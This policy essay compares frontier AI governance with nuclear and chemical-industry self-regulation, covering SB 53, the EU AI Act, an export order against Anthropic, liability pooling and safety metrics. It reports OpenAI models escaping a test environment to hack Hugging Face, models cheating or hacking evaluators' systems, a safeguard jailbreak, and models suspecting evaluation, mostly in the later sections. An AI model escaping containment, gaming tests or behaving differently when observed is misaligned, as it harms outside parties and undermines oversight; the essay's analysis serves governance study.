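California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the American law closest to backed self-regulation of frontier AI. It applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model at release, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Each company writes its own framework, but California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow that framework.

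This makes some voluntary promises enforceable, which is an improvement. But a company can rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it, and the state cannot order a company to hold back a model. The maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's revenue and less than the NRC's fine over Peach Bottom, even before adjusting for inflation.

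New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It follows SB 53 closely but requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeated violations. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was much closer to a licensing requirement, because it would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature agreed to drop that ban.

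Congress could override both laws. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026 on a bipartisan discussion draft that would set up a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce any risks that could affect the whole European market, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Its AI Office can demand documents, test a model and inspect source code. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

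The Act also lets the industry help with the details. Independent experts drafted a code of practice after consulting companies and others, and a provider that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Meta still has to obey the Act, just as a utility that ignored INPO would still have to obey the NRC. The main difference from nuclear licensing is that a provider does not need the Commission's approval before it releases a model, so the Commission usually has to find a problem before it acts.

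The US president has relied on voluntary measures. An executive order of June 2, 2026 told agencies to design, by August 1, a framework under which developers could engage with the government before releasing a model, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

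The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary too, though the White House was considering whether to give it legal force (Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). The FTC can sue companies that deceive their customers, so it might sue a signatory that flagrantly broke its promises, but the promises are general enough to make such a case difficult.

| Measure | Can it stop a release? | Can officials inspect? | Can they fine? |
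|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | No; they receive companies' reports | Yes, up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | It gives no power to test models; a new office oversees developers | Yes, up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | No approval is necessary, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model | Yes | Yes, up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
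| June 2026 executive order | Not by its own terms | Only if companies cooperate | No |
| White House accord | No | No; companies bring in their own auditors | No |

### The order against Anthropic

On June 12, ten days after the president disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off access to two frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

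The department did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it most likely used export control regulations. Under these, the department can send a company an "is informed" letter that immediately requires it to get a license, without the usual public consultation. Officials had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time they had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It is far from clear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, presumably because members thought the existing law did not cover it.

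Anthropic and the government disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, presenting the government's position, said that a trusted partner of both had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyberweapon. He said Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the partner had found only a narrow jailbreak, which revealed minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reported that Anthropic objected to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users over such a finding. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

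Two weeks after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 without a license (Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and said it undercut AI safety and governance worldwide.

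*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare in October, described the result as a de facto licensing system. Conner had argued this at length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The argument rests on a sequence of events. The government removed Anthropic's models. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and shared their names with officials. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a general release. In early August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework but declined to publish it, and by then companies had seen what might happen to one that refused.

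Conner is right that this works like licensing from a company's point of view. OpenAI went along with the limited launch even though Altman publicly called it "bad news". But applicants for an ordinary license can read the criteria, whereas nobody outside this process could say which models the framework covered or who was allowed to see it. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for information about the framework in September, as announced in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

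### Whether this power can do the NRC's job

The export-control order was faster than any measure in the state laws. It also made a competitor more cooperative, much as the NRC's power to close reactors encourages cooperation. The government could probably stop a company within a day from releasing a model that could clearly help people cause a catastrophe. Conner, a critic of the administration, accepts that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

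The stoppages at Peach Bottom and Anthropic each began with a tip from a business partner who had seen the problem firsthand. The NRC spent a week checking the tip, gave its reason in a public order and warned other plants about what had happened. It required a recovery plan, questioned the utility's executives at a public meeting, evaluated the revised plan in writing and voted on whether the plant could restart. "Reasonable assurance" is a vague standard, so the NRC had plenty of discretion. But the utility knew who would decide and what it had to submit, and it could ask for a hearing or go to court.

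Anthropic had much less information to work from. The department did not publish the letter, its evidence or a test that the models had to pass. The 2018 export control law also exempts decisions like this one from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. Four days before the letter arrived, *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) had similarly argued that the June executive order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking.

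Without published standards, it is hard to tell whether the government restricted a model for safety or political reasons. The Defense Department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. The order may still have been justified, but companies and the public had no good way to check. Conner worries that a president could block one company's model while letting a favored competitor release its own.

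Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials keep the tests classified but disclose the level of capability that triggers a review. Export controls on computer hardware already use public measures such as processor speed.

Export controls also cover too little. An order about foreign access doesn't stop American employees from using a dangerous model inside the company or improve how the company trains the next one. The NRC had inspectors at Peach Bottom before, during and after the shutdown. They missed the sleeping operators, but they helped the agency judge whether the plant had changed. The Commerce Department has no equivalent inspectors at AI companies.

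The most serious problem for self-regulation may be the risk that companies tell one another less. INPO's reports could be frank partly because NRC inspectors could not base regulatory action on them. An AI company that shares a new jailbreak with its competitors has no such protection, and one of them could report it to the White House. Passing SAFA's tests would not protect a company from an export order either, since the government has not said that it would consider the results.

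The existing power is adequate for an emergency but poorly suited to the routine work of a licensing regulator. Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. This would fix much of what was wrong in June. Someone else would still have to do the routine inspections, and a body like SAFA could reasonably do some of them if an agency supervised it.

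### Australia's planned regulator

Australia has announced plans for something closer to an ordinary regulator. In September 2026 the government ordered a rapid review after OpenAI reported that one of its models had gained unauthorized access in June to a data portal linked to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. On November 10 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and promised legislation to create a regulator, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

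Every frontier AI company operating in Australia would have to let independent evaluators examine its models, maintain security controls throughout development and use, and quickly report incidents to the government. Companies would also have to assess risks and keep publishing information about their safety frameworks (White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*). The regulator could impose significant penalties, and the review also asked the government to consider criminal penalties for the worst violations.

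These duties resemble what Amodei and Hassabis say companies should do, with a public body to enforce them. The law would require independent evaluation, so a company could not end it when the findings became inconvenient. However, the announced powers do not include blocking a model before release. Unless the legislation adds that power, the Australian regulator may be unable to prevent a dangerous release, although it will be able to punish the company afterwards.

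## Whether an accident at one company harms them all

Nuclear operators had reason to be careful not only because of official penalties but also because an accident at one company could harm them all. This shared fate also gave them a reason to inspect one another. A few dozen utilities can watch each other more easily than a thousand factories can, but an industry can have few firms without having a shared fate, and frontier AI may be an example.

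### How few firms there are

INPO had roughly 55 member utilities in the 1980s, far more than the number of frontier AI developers today. Six American companies signed the White House accord, and one of them, Nvidia, mainly sells chips. Adding Amazon, Microsoft and the strongest Chinese and European developers probably gives a total between 10 and 20, depending on how close to the leaders a company must be to count.

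Having few companies in an industry does help in some ways. Their chief executives can all meet together, and each will soon notice if another stops cooperating. A large firm also bears more of its industry's losses. King and Lenox's 2000 study of American chemical companies, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, gives the example of DuPont, which had so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation that protecting it could be worthwhile even if smaller firms benefited without contributing.

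But a small group has trouble disciplining its members. INPO could suspend one of its 22 members and still cover nearly the whole industry. SAFA has three founders, so expelling one would remove a third of the group and perhaps the most capable models. Inspectors are also harder to find, because many of the people best qualified to inspect OpenAI work for its direct competitors, while INPO can borrow engineers from utilities that sell power in other states.

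### When rivals have a reason to police each other

In a hypothetical industry, fifty operators run one plant each. An accident at any plant costs every operator $1 billion, perhaps because the government closes all the plants for a while. Each plant has a 2 percent chance of an accident in any year, which is far higher than a real reactor's. An operator can cut its plant's chance to 0.5 percent by spending $40 million a year.

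The precaution lowers the chance of an accident by 1.5 percentage points, so it saves the operator an average of $15 million a year (0.015 × $1 billion). That is $25 million less than it costs, so a selfish operator would skip it. But it also saves each of the other 49 operators $15 million, for an industry total of $750 million. If all fifty operators take the precaution, each spends $40 million a year and avoids average losses of $750 million. All fifty therefore have good reason to pay for an inspection system that makes everybody comply, even though each would rather skip the precaution itself.

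Larger firms make the problem easier. An operator that owned ten of the fifty plants, and lost $1 billion on each after an accident, would save $150 million a year by taking the precaution at just one, so it would need no pressure from its peers to act.

Now suppose that customers can switch. After an accident, each rival still loses $1 billion to new rules and public alarm, but it gains $1.2 billion from customers who leave the company that had the accident, so it ends up $200 million ahead.

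| | Everyone loses $1 billion | Each rival also gains $1.2 billion in customers |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of an accident on each rival | Loses $1 billion | Gains $200 million |
| Average yearly effect on each rival of one company's precaution | Saves $15 million | Costs $3 million |
| Financial reason to police that company | Yes | No |

Rivals might still want to prevent accidents for decent reasons, but they no longer have a financial motive.

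For each of 49 rivals to gain $1.2 billion in business, the company that had the accident would have to lose $58.8 billion, which is implausible for a utility. If it had only four rivals, the loss would be $4.8 billion, which is quite possible for a large AI company. Shared fate can therefore be weaker in an industry with few firms, because each rival gets a larger share of the customers who leave.

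Customer switching also gives the careless company a stronger motive to take the precaution. In the five-company version, an accident costs it $5.8 billion, so the precaution saves it an average of $87 million a year, more than twice the precaution's cost. If customers reliably punished carelessness, companies might not need to police each other much. But this works only if customers notice the carelessness and the company expects to survive long enough to bear the loss. Customer switching also doesn't account for harm to people who are not the company's customers.

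### How nuclear operators share the bill

The real nuclear industry was much closer to the first version of the example. Most customers could not switch, and governments sometimes closed plants where nothing had gone wrong. After Three Mile Island, the NRC temporarily shut the other operating reactors built by the same manufacturer. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany closed eight of its reactors and later retired the rest.

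American law adds a financial form of shared fate. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress has amended several times, compensation for people outside a damaged plant comes from two layers of money:

- **Private insurance.** The operator must carry $500 million of liability cover for each site.
- **Retrospective premiums.** If the damage exceeds that sum, every operator in the country pays a share of the rest, whoever caused the accident. The maximum is about $158 million per reactor for each accident, and an operator pays no more than about $25 million per reactor in any year.

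With about 95 reactors in the scheme, the two layers provide roughly $16 billion in coverage, including a possible surcharge for legal costs. An operator with ten reactors could owe nearly $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant. No operator has ever had to pay a retrospective premium, because private insurance covered the roughly $71 million in claims and legal costs from Three Mile Island. In 2024 Congress extended the act to 2065.

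The premiums probably had little to do with INPO's founding. In 1979, when INPO was founded, the maximum was only $5 million per reactor, and Congress did not raise it to $63 million until 1988. Fear of losing the whole industry must have mattered much more.

Pooling also gives each operator less reason to be careful, even as it gives the others a reason to watch their peers. Beyond the first $500 million, the operator that caused the accident pays the same premium per reactor as everyone else. The act also caps what the industry owes. Japan's government has estimated the cost of Fukushima at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. After an American accident on that scale, Congress would have to decide who paid the amount above the cap.

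The operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, partly addresses this problem. It covers damage to the plants and the cost of replacing their power during a long shutdown. It can bill all its members for extra premiums after a large loss, so each operator has a reason to care about the worst-run plant. It also takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums, which gives operators a reason to run their own plants well even before anything goes wrong. These incentives may not be enough, since the insurer of the Peach Bottom plant had access to INPO's reports and this did not fix the plant.

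### What AI insurance and liability offer

AI companies have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson pool, so if one company's model causes harm, its competitors owe nothing. The company's own liability is uncertain. Forlini (2026) notes in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* that the law is unclear on whether an AI agent counts as an extension of the company that built it. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable if they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that lead to real hacks (BNN Bloomberg, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). That is a sensible position, but a court might not adopt it.

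Ordinary insurers are wary of covering AI. In 2025 several asked American regulators to let them exclude it from business policies, and standard exclusions for generative AI became available in January 2026. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks in 2025. That year Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case, which suggests that one large claim could use up such a policy.

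Specialist insurers have begun to fill the gap. The startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines a safety standard for AI agents with audits and insurance, much as the nuclear insurer uses INPO's ratings. But it mainly serves businesses that sell or use agents, and insuring them gives OpenAI no financial reason to worry about how Google trains its models.

A law could give AI companies a reason to police each other. The researcher Cristian Trout argued in 2024 that frontier developers should have strict but limited liability for catastrophic accidents, with compulsory insurance, on the nuclear model. A law could go further by adding retrospective premiums, which every company would pay after an accident at any one of them. In the worked example, a premium of more than $200 million per company would turn each rival's gain from an accident back into a loss.

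Such a premium would do more to change incentives than to compensate victims. Five companies paying $300 million each would raise $1.5 billion, but Amodei fears a network of hijacked computers that could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The scheme would also have to be compulsory, because a company that thought itself safer than its competitors would have good reason to stay out.

### Responsible Care

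American chemical companies shared a reputation, but their self-regulation program had almost no penalties. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. King and Lenox report that, according to industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's main trade association therefore created the self-regulation program, called Responsible Care, and required all its members to adopt it.

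The program had ten principles and six codes, containing more than 100 management practices. It set no target for how much a company had to reduce its pollution. A company could arguably satisfy the code on preventing pollution by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the program, but it had not expelled anyone.

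King and Lenox tested whether this worked, using the reports on toxic emissions that factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and estimated what a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit each year. They could then see whether members' plants were unusually dirty and whether those plants became cleaner faster than other companies' plants.

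King and Lenox found that members tended to be larger, more focused on chemicals and better known, as measured by whether business students recognized their names. Members also polluted more than similar companies. In the simpler comparison, they improved more slowly than nonmembers. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but there was still no sign that the program helped. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in this period, so members could honestly report great progress that the program had not caused.

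King and Lenox think some firms joined to hide poor performance, since membership made careful and careless companies look alike. They acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

A bigger difficulty is that companies chose whether to join. A company that found pollution hard to reduce might have joined to get advice, which would make the program look worse than it was. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft of their own study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also criticize the production figures that King and Lenox used. A factory whose output had fallen by 20 percent might report the ratio of its new output to its old as 0.8, 8 or 80.

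Gamper-Rabindran and Finger accounted for companies choosing whether to join by looking at each company's other plants. If local pressure at a New Jersey plant leads Dow to join, for example, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member. The pressure in New Jersey has no direct effect on pollution in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to come from the program. This assumes that the Louisiana plant does not copy cleaner methods from New Jersey. They checked this assumption statistically, but it is still the weakest part of the method.

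The draft found no average reduction in pollution relative to a plant's output, and increases of 7 to 9 percent in some versions of the analysis. The final study, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that the program raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants. Pollution was falling by about 4 percent a year across the sample, so the increase was equivalent to losing about four years of progress. Because the estimate changed a good deal between versions, the lack of any benefit is more believable than the exact size of the harm.

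But when the same two economists studied accidents, also in 2013, they found that the program seems to have reduced the number at members' plants by roughly two thirds. Shared fate may explain the difference. Another Bhopal would have hurt every chemical company, while few people outside a company would notice if one plant's routine emissions fell slowly. If so, a program without penalties can work reasonably well on dangers that all its members fear, but badly on others.

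Responsible Care therefore doesn't show that self-regulation without penalties always fails, but it does show that a good reputation can protect members that have not earned it. King and Lenox also point out that INPO had fewer members, that they competed less with each other, and that the NRC could punish offenders, so the results from the chemical industry are weak evidence about INPO.

Researchers could test Responsible Care only because many chemical companies stayed out. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe that nearly all firms in a more concentrated industry usually join such a program at once, as the nuclear operators did. If every leading AI company joined SAFA on the same day, it would also be hard to tell how much SAFA had improved safety.

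### How the chemical industry tightened its rules

The trade association gradually became stricter. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, it set a deadline of the end of 1999 for members to adopt every practice. From 1996 it also gave the names of slow members to a committee of its board, which urged them to do more, and some members reportedly resigned. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and circulate the list among them, much as INPO shows chief executives one another's ratings.

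The association also offered outside reviews from 1994, but only about half the members had undergone one by July 2000. The reviewers checked whether a company had a plan for, say, a spill on the road, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who could read it. In 2002 the association adopted compulsory third-party certification, which it phased in over the next few years. Both pollution studies stop before then, so they don't measure how well the certified program works.

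Chemical distributors, which buy from the manufacturers and deliver to their customers, went further and acted sooner. From the late 1990s, their trade association required on-site audits by an outside firm, and it expelled nine companies that refused. It could be strict because the manufacturers were already inspecting distributors and might stop doing business with a bad one. Many distributors also preferred a single audit to a separate one from every supplier.

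This may be a better model for AI than Responsible Care itself. Banks, hospitals and government departments buy a lot of AI, and losing them as customers would hurt a developer that failed an audit more than a competitor's disapproval would. Large buyers could require certification from every developer, whether or not an accident at one company harmed the others.

### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

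In July 2026 AI companies had their first well-known accident of this kind. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed on July 16 that an autonomous agent had broken into its servers. According to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?*, OpenAI then admitted that two of its models were responsible. The models had broken out of a test environment while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities with the usual safeguards removed. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by September 30, OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organizations about misbehavior by its models.

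Other companies had the same problem as OpenAI. Anthropic found three similar cases when it searched its own records. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that a model from an unnamed company had tried to hack the institute's testing systems, and that every frontier model it tested had attempted to cheat. Whether the companies share a fate, however, depends on who bears the consequences of an accident.

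**Customers** do not seem to have punished any company much. OpenAI's annualized revenue grew by 50 percent between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). The incident came early in the third quarter. Revenue then stayed flat for two months, but insiders mainly blamed the disappointing launch of GPT-6.2. The hack may have driven away some customers and slowed growth, but a large effect is hard to see in these figures.

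**Investors** also reacted less than one might expect. In August Forlini thought the incident would probably affect the price of OpenAI's planned share sale. OpenAI has since struggled to raise money, but its losses and slowing sales are enough to explain that. Anthropic, despite its own incidents, sold shares to the public in November and raised $81 billion, the most in history. Investors plainly see the fortunes of AI companies as connected in other respects. AI stocks as a group fell in October after bad news about OpenAI's sales, as *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) describes, but they did not visibly do so after a safety failure.

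**Governments** responded to both OpenAI and the industry. Several actions were directed at OpenAI alone:

- Fifteen state attorneys general told it to preserve its records of the hack, as Stan (2026) reports in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*.
- Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies information about its models.
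- California's attorney general opened another investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the start of October.

Other measures would affect its competitors too. The FTC began an industry-wide investigation and planned to question executives from several companies. An official told Reuters that the agency already had concerns but that the hack made them more urgent. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). The White House accord followed within weeks, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly circulated an early version of its commitments, although Meta had nothing to do with the hack.

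So far, frontier AI companies share the political consequences of an accident at one of them, but very few of the commercial consequences. Even the political consequences have done OpenAI's competitors little harm, since the accord is voluntary and Congress has not passed the Sanders bill. The threat of more regulation may also be weaker than it was for nuclear operators, who dreaded it. Amodei and Hassabis say they want more regulation, and a company with that view has less reason to police its competitors to prevent it. Companies would have more reason to fear a long compulsory pause, because all of them would lose a great deal of money.

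The accident was also small. Nobody was hurt, and Forlini estimates that OpenAI's investigation used perhaps $7 million worth of computing time. Three Mile Island injured nobody either, but it frightened the people who financed every other reactor. An AI accident that shut down hospitals might well turn customers and governments against every developer. Amodei wrote in September that each frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. This is good advice, but companies would hardly need it if the hack had cost them money.

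Competitors did put some pressure on OpenAI. Within days, other AI executives asked it to explain what had happened (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for the agents' records and for $100 million in computing power for cyber defense (Ticong, *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*, 2026). OpenAI later published a detailed report, as promised, and many people praised its openness.

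But the executives had to ask in public, because they had no right to look for themselves. OpenAI also dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of the three had been OpenAI's contact with the outside groups reviewing the incident. OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information and broken its rules, which may be true. An INPO team has its own access to a nuclear plant, so it does not need to rely on employees willing to risk their jobs.

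## Whether safety can be measured and compared

Access helps inspectors only if they can tell a safe plant from a dangerous one. INPO's inspectors could do this fairly well, partly because reactors have minor failures often enough to count and every plant counts them the same way. Frontier AI companies have no comparable measure, so it is hard to say which of two companies is safer or whether either is improving.

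### How nuclear operators keep score

The best-known nuclear indicator is the unplanned automatic shutdown, or scram. When instruments detect a dangerous condition, such as a loss of cooling water, they trigger the control rods, which stop the chain reaction within seconds. A scram rarely hurts anybody, but it means that something has gone wrong. The plant then needs working pumps and valves to remove the heat that the fuel still gives off, and an accident can follow, as it did at Three Mile Island.

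In the 1980s INPO and the utilities settled on a set of safety indicators that included scrams (emergency reactor shutdowns), workers' radiation doses, the reliability of backup safety systems and leaks from fuel rods. Scrams are counted per 7,000 hours of operation, about 80 percent of a year, so that a plant does not look good just because it was closed for months for repairs. The NRC has used a similar measure since 2000 and pays extra attention to a plant with more than three scrams per 7,000 hours.

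In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven automatic scrams. By 1990 it had one or two, and since about 2000 most reactors have had none in most years. The combined radiation dose of workers at an average reactor fell from nearly 800 person-rem in 1980 to under 100 by 2010.

INPO probably deserves some of the credit for the decline in scrams, but other causes contributed. A scram can cost the owner a day or more of electricity sales, so utilities had a commercial reason to prevent them. New reactors also tend to scram more often until their staff have found the faults, and dozens of American reactors started up in the 1980s, so some improvement would have come with age. The NRC was getting stricter at the same time. Scrams became rarer in other countries too, although this is weak evidence against INPO's influence because foreign operators adopted many of its methods.

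Scram counts also miss slow or unusual dangers. Davis-Besse had good published indicators while acid was eating through its reactor lid, because corrosion does not set off an automatic shutdown. A low scram rate also does not show whether a sea wall is high enough for a tsunami. The NRC partly fills this gap by studying "precursors", real events that could have led to a core melt, and calculating how likely a melt was given what else could have failed. That calculation requires a fairly complete list of the ways a reactor can fail, and nobody has such a list for an AI model.

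An indicator can also change behavior for the worse. The original measure left out shutdowns that operators start by hand, partly to avoid discouraging them from stopping a reactor when they see trouble. When the NRC decided to count these shutdowns too, the industry objected for the same reason.

### What thirty uneventful releases would show

An AI company might instead point out that it has released many models without a disaster. Simple statistics show how little this proves.

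Suppose that every release has the same chance *p* of causing a serious accident, and that the releases are independent of each other. The chance of getting through *n* releases without an accident is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to *e*<sup>−*np*</sup>. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

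| Releases without an accident | Approximate upper bound (3/*n*) | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Thirty releases without an accident rule out only accident rates above about 10 percent per release. The true rate could be far lower, but thirty releases are too few to establish that. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent would take about 300 releases without an accident.

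Core melts are also too rare for nuclear operators to confirm from experience alone that reactors are safe enough. American reactors have run for roughly 4,600 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core melt, which gives an upper bound on the melt rate of about 1 in 1,500 per reactor per year. The NRC's benchmark is 1 in 10,000, and confirming that reactors meet it would take about 30,000 reactor-years without a melt. This is a large part of why the industry counts scrams (emergency shutdowns) and studies precursors (events that could have led to a melt).

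Even the weak inference from 30 releases is too strong for AI, because the models keep changing. Suppose the first 29 models were too weak to cause a serious accident, and the 30th has a 20 percent chance of causing one. The company would have an 80 percent chance of finishing all 30 releases without a serious accident, and the first 29 would provide no evidence about the danger of the 30th. The record could also make later models look more dangerous than they are, since safeguards improve too.

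The releases are also not independent, because a company reuses training methods, data and safeguards from one model to the next. The same hidden flaw could be in all of them, so 30 releases may provide only as much evidence as a few independent trials. A model that has caused no accident may still cause one, because people keep finding new uses for it.

### The zone of ambiguity

Companies therefore test models for dangerous capabilities before anything goes wrong. Anthropic's original safety framework, from 2023, set capability thresholds and promised stronger safeguards for any model that crossed one. The company also hoped that crossing a threshold would give it clear evidence to persuade competitors and governments to act.

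Anthropic (2026) admitted in a February 2026 revision that this had mostly not worked. The thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it. The revision also dropped the company's earlier commitment to pause.

Biology was Anthropic's main example of what it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either, because a model that answers questions about viruses well will not necessarily help an amateur make one. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

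The company made the careful choice and added the stronger safeguards anyway, but a competitor that wanted to skip them could have used the same results to justify doing nothing. By contrast, a nuclear operator can tell clearly whether a scram (an emergency reactor shutdown) has occurred.

A numerical threshold does not necessarily help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, defines one threshold partly as a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI automating the research. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if models would normally become 9 times better in a year by some measure of effective computing power, they would instead become 81 times better (9 × 9).

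In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document, where its central estimate was just below two and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR used the private data to calculate a figure of 1.97 from one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low at the time, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

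This could have happened without anyone acting in bad faith. But when an estimate is 1.97 and the threshold is 2, the company has a lot of room to choose the answer that suits it.

### Models that suspect a test

A reactor behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is present, but its operators may behave differently. The operators who slept on duty at Peach Bottom, for example, were presumably awake when visitors came through. AI models are becoming more like the operators in that they may behave differently when observed.

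The UK AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on December 2, 2026. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it would have otherwise. Anthropic tried to find out how often the suspicion mattered by using tools that read a model's internal states. In its behavioral audit of Mythos 5.2, a sense of being tested seemed to shape a substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. However, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the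 model's behavior changed, or by how much.

That missing estimate matters because a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves 1 percent of the time when it suspects a test and 10 percent of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of evaluation runs, evaluators will see a rate of about 1.4 percent. If it suspects one in only 5 percent of real tasks, the rate in real use will be about 9.6 percent, seven times as high. These numbers are invented, but they show why running more tests would not help, since a larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves when it suspects a test.

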